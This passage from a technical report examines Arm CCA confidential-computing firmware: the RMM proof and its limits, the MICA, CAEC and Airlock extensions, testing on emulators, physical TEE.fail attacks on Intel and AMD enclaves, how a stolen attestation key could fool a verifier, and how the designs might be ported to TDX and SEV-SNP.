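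The proof connects the code to the ideal machine through 45 layers, each a simpler description of the one below. It is about 20,600 lines long, but Li and colleagues say that a reader needs to trust only the 200 or so that describe the ideal machine. The proof also accounts for several processor cores running the firmware at once, and for Arm processors carrying out memory operations in a different order from the program's.

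The work uncovered bugs. In the most serious one, the firmware returned control to the host without clearing some registers, which could still hold a realm's data. Arm's developers confirmed the bugs and used the results to improve the firmware.

The proof leaves out about 600 lines of start-up code and the cryptographic library that the RMM uses for attestation. A client's evidence about a realm depends on that library. Li and colleagues also exclude side channels and attackers with physical access.

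The firmware has grown since then. The prototype RMM had about 3,500 lines, while *More Granular, Less Trust* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 33,000 in a recent one. A proof about one version of the code does not automatically apply to later versions. Columbia Engineering, where most of the team behind the proof worked, says that adapting proofs after each update is a challenge for the whole field, and that the team was developing faster ways to do it. In 2023, Li and colleagues wrote that formal methods were still part of the firmware's development.

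In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested components of the RMM with a model checker, a tool that automatically searches code for violations of its specification. They found specification failures and warn that relying on a single verification tool may let bugs through.

### Why the proofs do not extend to MICA

CAEC, MICA and Airlock modify the RMM, and none includes a proof of the modified code. MICA's additions alone are longer than the entire RMM that Li and colleagues verified.

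Redoing the old proof on the new code would not work either, because the extensions change what must be proved. Li and colleagues show that each page of a realm's data belongs to exactly one realm, at exactly one address, and use this to establish that no other realm can observe a change to the page. CAEC deliberately breaks that rule, since a shared page has to appear in two realms. A new proof would need a rule that allows a page to appear in several realms if they all agreed to share it and each has only the access it was given.

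The old proof also allows a realm to disclose its own data. In the ideal machine, the realm can do so by writing to memory that the host can read, or by leaving values in registers when it calls the host. MICA's policies restrict both paths, so a proof of MICA would have to show that a realm cannot use them without permission. The ideal machine would also need an addition to cover Airlock's direct signals between realms.

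In the CAEC paper, Abdollahi and colleagues leave extending the existing formal models of CCA to future work. They point to Cerberus, whose designers verified a simpler kind of sharing in which enclaves can read common memory but not write to it. Until someone does a similar verification for MICA, a client's confidence in its firmware has to come from tests and from reading the code.

### What QEMU and OpenCCA can test

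The tests have limits too, because the researchers had no CCA processor to run them on. They used two kinds of substitute.

Emulators such as QEMU let researchers check that realms start, that the RMM accepts or rejects the right policies, and that applications run, but not measure how fast any of this would be on real hardware. CAEC ran without errors or stalls on Arm's own emulator, the Fixed Virtual Platform.

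OpenCCA, by contrast, runs at the speed of a real chip, but the chip on its test board lacks CCA's hardware. OpenCCA therefore divides the board's ordinary software into two parts, one for the host and one for the RMM and the realms, and a modified Monitor switches between them. The chip does not check which world a page of memory belongs to, so a hostile host could read the realms' memory. This means OpenCCA cannot test the memory protection that everything else depends on. The Arm development board on which Li and colleagues estimated CCA's speed had the same limitation.

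OpenCCA's timings could be too low or too high. A real CCA processor checks the ownership of memory as programs use it, which may affect memory access and caching in ways the board does not reproduce. But the board also slows some operations unnecessarily, because control passes from the Airlock realm to the host and back each time the network port or disk finishes a task. Newer Arm interrupt controllers can notify a running virtual machine directly, and Abdollahi and colleagues expect Airlock's overhead to fall once CCA supports this for realms.

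Some of Airlock's protections also depend on hardware features that the prototype did not have:

- **Hidden signals.** The board's interrupt controller has no separate category for realms, so the host can see that a signal between them is pending. Arm's GICv5 design keeps the state of such interrupts out of the host's reach, and Airlock relies on it to hide signals completely.
- **Trusted devices.** The Airlock realm controls the network port directly. In a finished system, it would first have to attest the port and protect the path to it from the host. Arm plans to support this in version 1.1 of CCA, but the prototype's RMM implements version 1.0.

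In the CAEC paper, Abdollahi and colleagues expect the features planned for version 1.1 to make the RMM significantly larger. They note that this would reduce CAEC's share of the firmware. The total code that a client has to trust would still grow.

### The availability of CCA processors

The Airlock paper, which appeared in November 2026, reports finding no commercial processor with CCA, but it also names NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as examples of CCA-capable platforms. Both statements can be true if these designs support CCA but customers could not yet get a machine on which to use it. Four of the paper's eight authors work at Microsoft and should know Cobalt's design well, but the team tested Airlock on neither processor.

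A new Arm processor may not support CCA, because the hardware extension it requires is optional. If the processor does support it, the cloud provider still has to offer realms to its customers. For MICA or Airlock, the provider would also have to install the modified RMM. None of the papers on these systems reports a provider that has done this.

### Physical attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves

Cloud providers already rent out Intel and AMD enclaves, so researchers have been able to attack finished hardware. Several attacks published in 2025 used an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. All of them require physical access to the machine.

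Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes two earlier attacks of this kind, Battering RAM and Wiretap, which targeted SGX enclaves on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors. Those processors use older DDR4 memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue then extended Wiretap to the current type, DDR5, in an attack also called TEE.fail. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

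Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt enclave memory, but *TEE.fail* extracted cryptographic keys from both. In some cases these included the secret keys that sign attestation reports, taken from fully updated machines with trusted status. The attack therefore broke attestation as well as confidentiality.

Neither company changed its position. Intel replied that its enclaves are still not meant to withstand such physical attacks. In its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

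In the work on Arm, the threat models of CAEC and Airlock exclude physical attacks, as Li and colleagues' proof does, and MICA's assumes that the hardware works correctly. These assumptions are awkward in the running example, because nobody trusts the cloud provider, whose staff can open the machine. An enclave protects the user from the provider's software and from anyone who has broken into it remotely, but she still has to trust the provider to control physical access to its servers.

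On a phone or laptop, the user holds the machine, so the companies that put their model weights and passwords in realms would be the ones who have to worry about physical attacks by the user or a thief.

None of these attacks targeted Arm CCA, but there were no commercial CCA processors to attack, so this is only weak evidence that CCA would resist them. Arm's planned Memory Encryption Contexts would allow a separate key for each realm's memory, but Intel and AMD also encrypt enclave memory, and the attacks still worked. CCA's resistance will depend largely on how each chipmaker implements the encryption.

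### A stolen attestation key

Suppose someone has extracted the platform's signing key from a CCA machine, and the user in the running example then asks for a MICA group report before she sends her prompts.

The thief could write a false report and sign it. With the platform key, he could vouch for a realm key of his own and use that to sign the rest of the report. The user's checks would all succeed:

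1. She sends a random challenge. The thief includes it in the false report.
2. She compares the RMM's measurement with the version of MICA she accepts. The thief fills in the expected value.
3. She checks the network service's measurement and reads the policies. The thief copies them from a genuine report, where they appear in plain text.

She would then send her prompts to a program that might be running on an ordinary computer, with no enclave or restricted channels. The report would list exactly the policies she wanted, but no RMM would be enforcing them.

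Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading the memory of one machine, because the thief needs physical access only once and can then use the key elsewhere, against people whose data was never on the original machine. The fraud would work until verifiers stopped accepting the key, and nothing in the attestation report would warn the user. *TEE.fail* demonstrated this deception on existing hardware, where extracted keys made it possible to pass NVIDIA's attestation for confidential computing while running the graphics processor's work outside any enclave.

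A stolen attestation key would also weaken Airlock's ledger, whose first record is an attestation report. Existing entries would be safe, but someone who also had a key for writing to the ledger could start a false history that passed the auditor's checks.

### The same design on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

Al Sadi and colleagues describe MICA's design in general terms and list three requirements for an enclave platform. The platform's makers must be able to extend the firmware without changing the hardware, the firmware must be able to filter what passes between an enclave and the host, and enclaves must be able to share memory that the host cannot read. They built MICA only for Arm and left Intel TDX to future work. Protected shared memory causes most of the difficulty on other processors.

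| | Arm CCA | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps one CVM out of another's pages | The RMM | The TDX Module | A check in the processor |
| Memory encryption keys | Planned, with several possible in one realm | One for each CVM | One for each CVM |
| What protected shared memory requires | A modified RMM, which CAEC provides | A modified TDX Module and a key for each shared region | New hardware |

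Intel's TDX Module does much the same job as the RMM. It records the owner of every page and refuses to give one CVM a page that already belongs to another. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest in the CAEC paper that the module could relax this rule for CVMs that agree to share, and they know of no hardware limit to this. The module would also have to handle encryption, because each CVM's memory has its own key. The hardware can use different keys for different pages, so a shared region could have a separate key that both CVMs use. The CAEC paper only sketches this design, and a full version would need Intel's cooperation.

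AMD's SEV-SNP is harder to adapt. The processor itself keeps a table that can record only one owner for each page, and it blocks every other CVM from that page. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore conclude that CAEC's kind of sharing is impossible without new hardware. Each CVM also has its own memory key, so even if a second CVM got past the ownership check, it would decrypt the page with the wrong key and see meaningless data.

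If a bug in Arm's RMM mapped the agent's private page into the model's realm, CCA's hardware would allow the access because both realms belong to the same world. AMD's stricter check on SEV-SNP would block that access. The flexibility that made MICA possible on Arm therefore also makes firmware mistakes more dangerous.

Abdollahi and colleagues suggest another way to bring Airlock to Intel and AMD, which is to put the agent and the checking software in the same CVM at different privilege levels. Hecate, an earlier system, does something similar on AMD by running an unmodified operating system under a trusted hypervisor inside the CVM. The hypervisor can apply network firewall rules. This arrangement suits Airlock because its checking software is meant to have authority over the agent. It suits MICA less well because the agent's company and the model's company would have to put their programs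 in one CVM and accept the same monitor, as they would with Omega.
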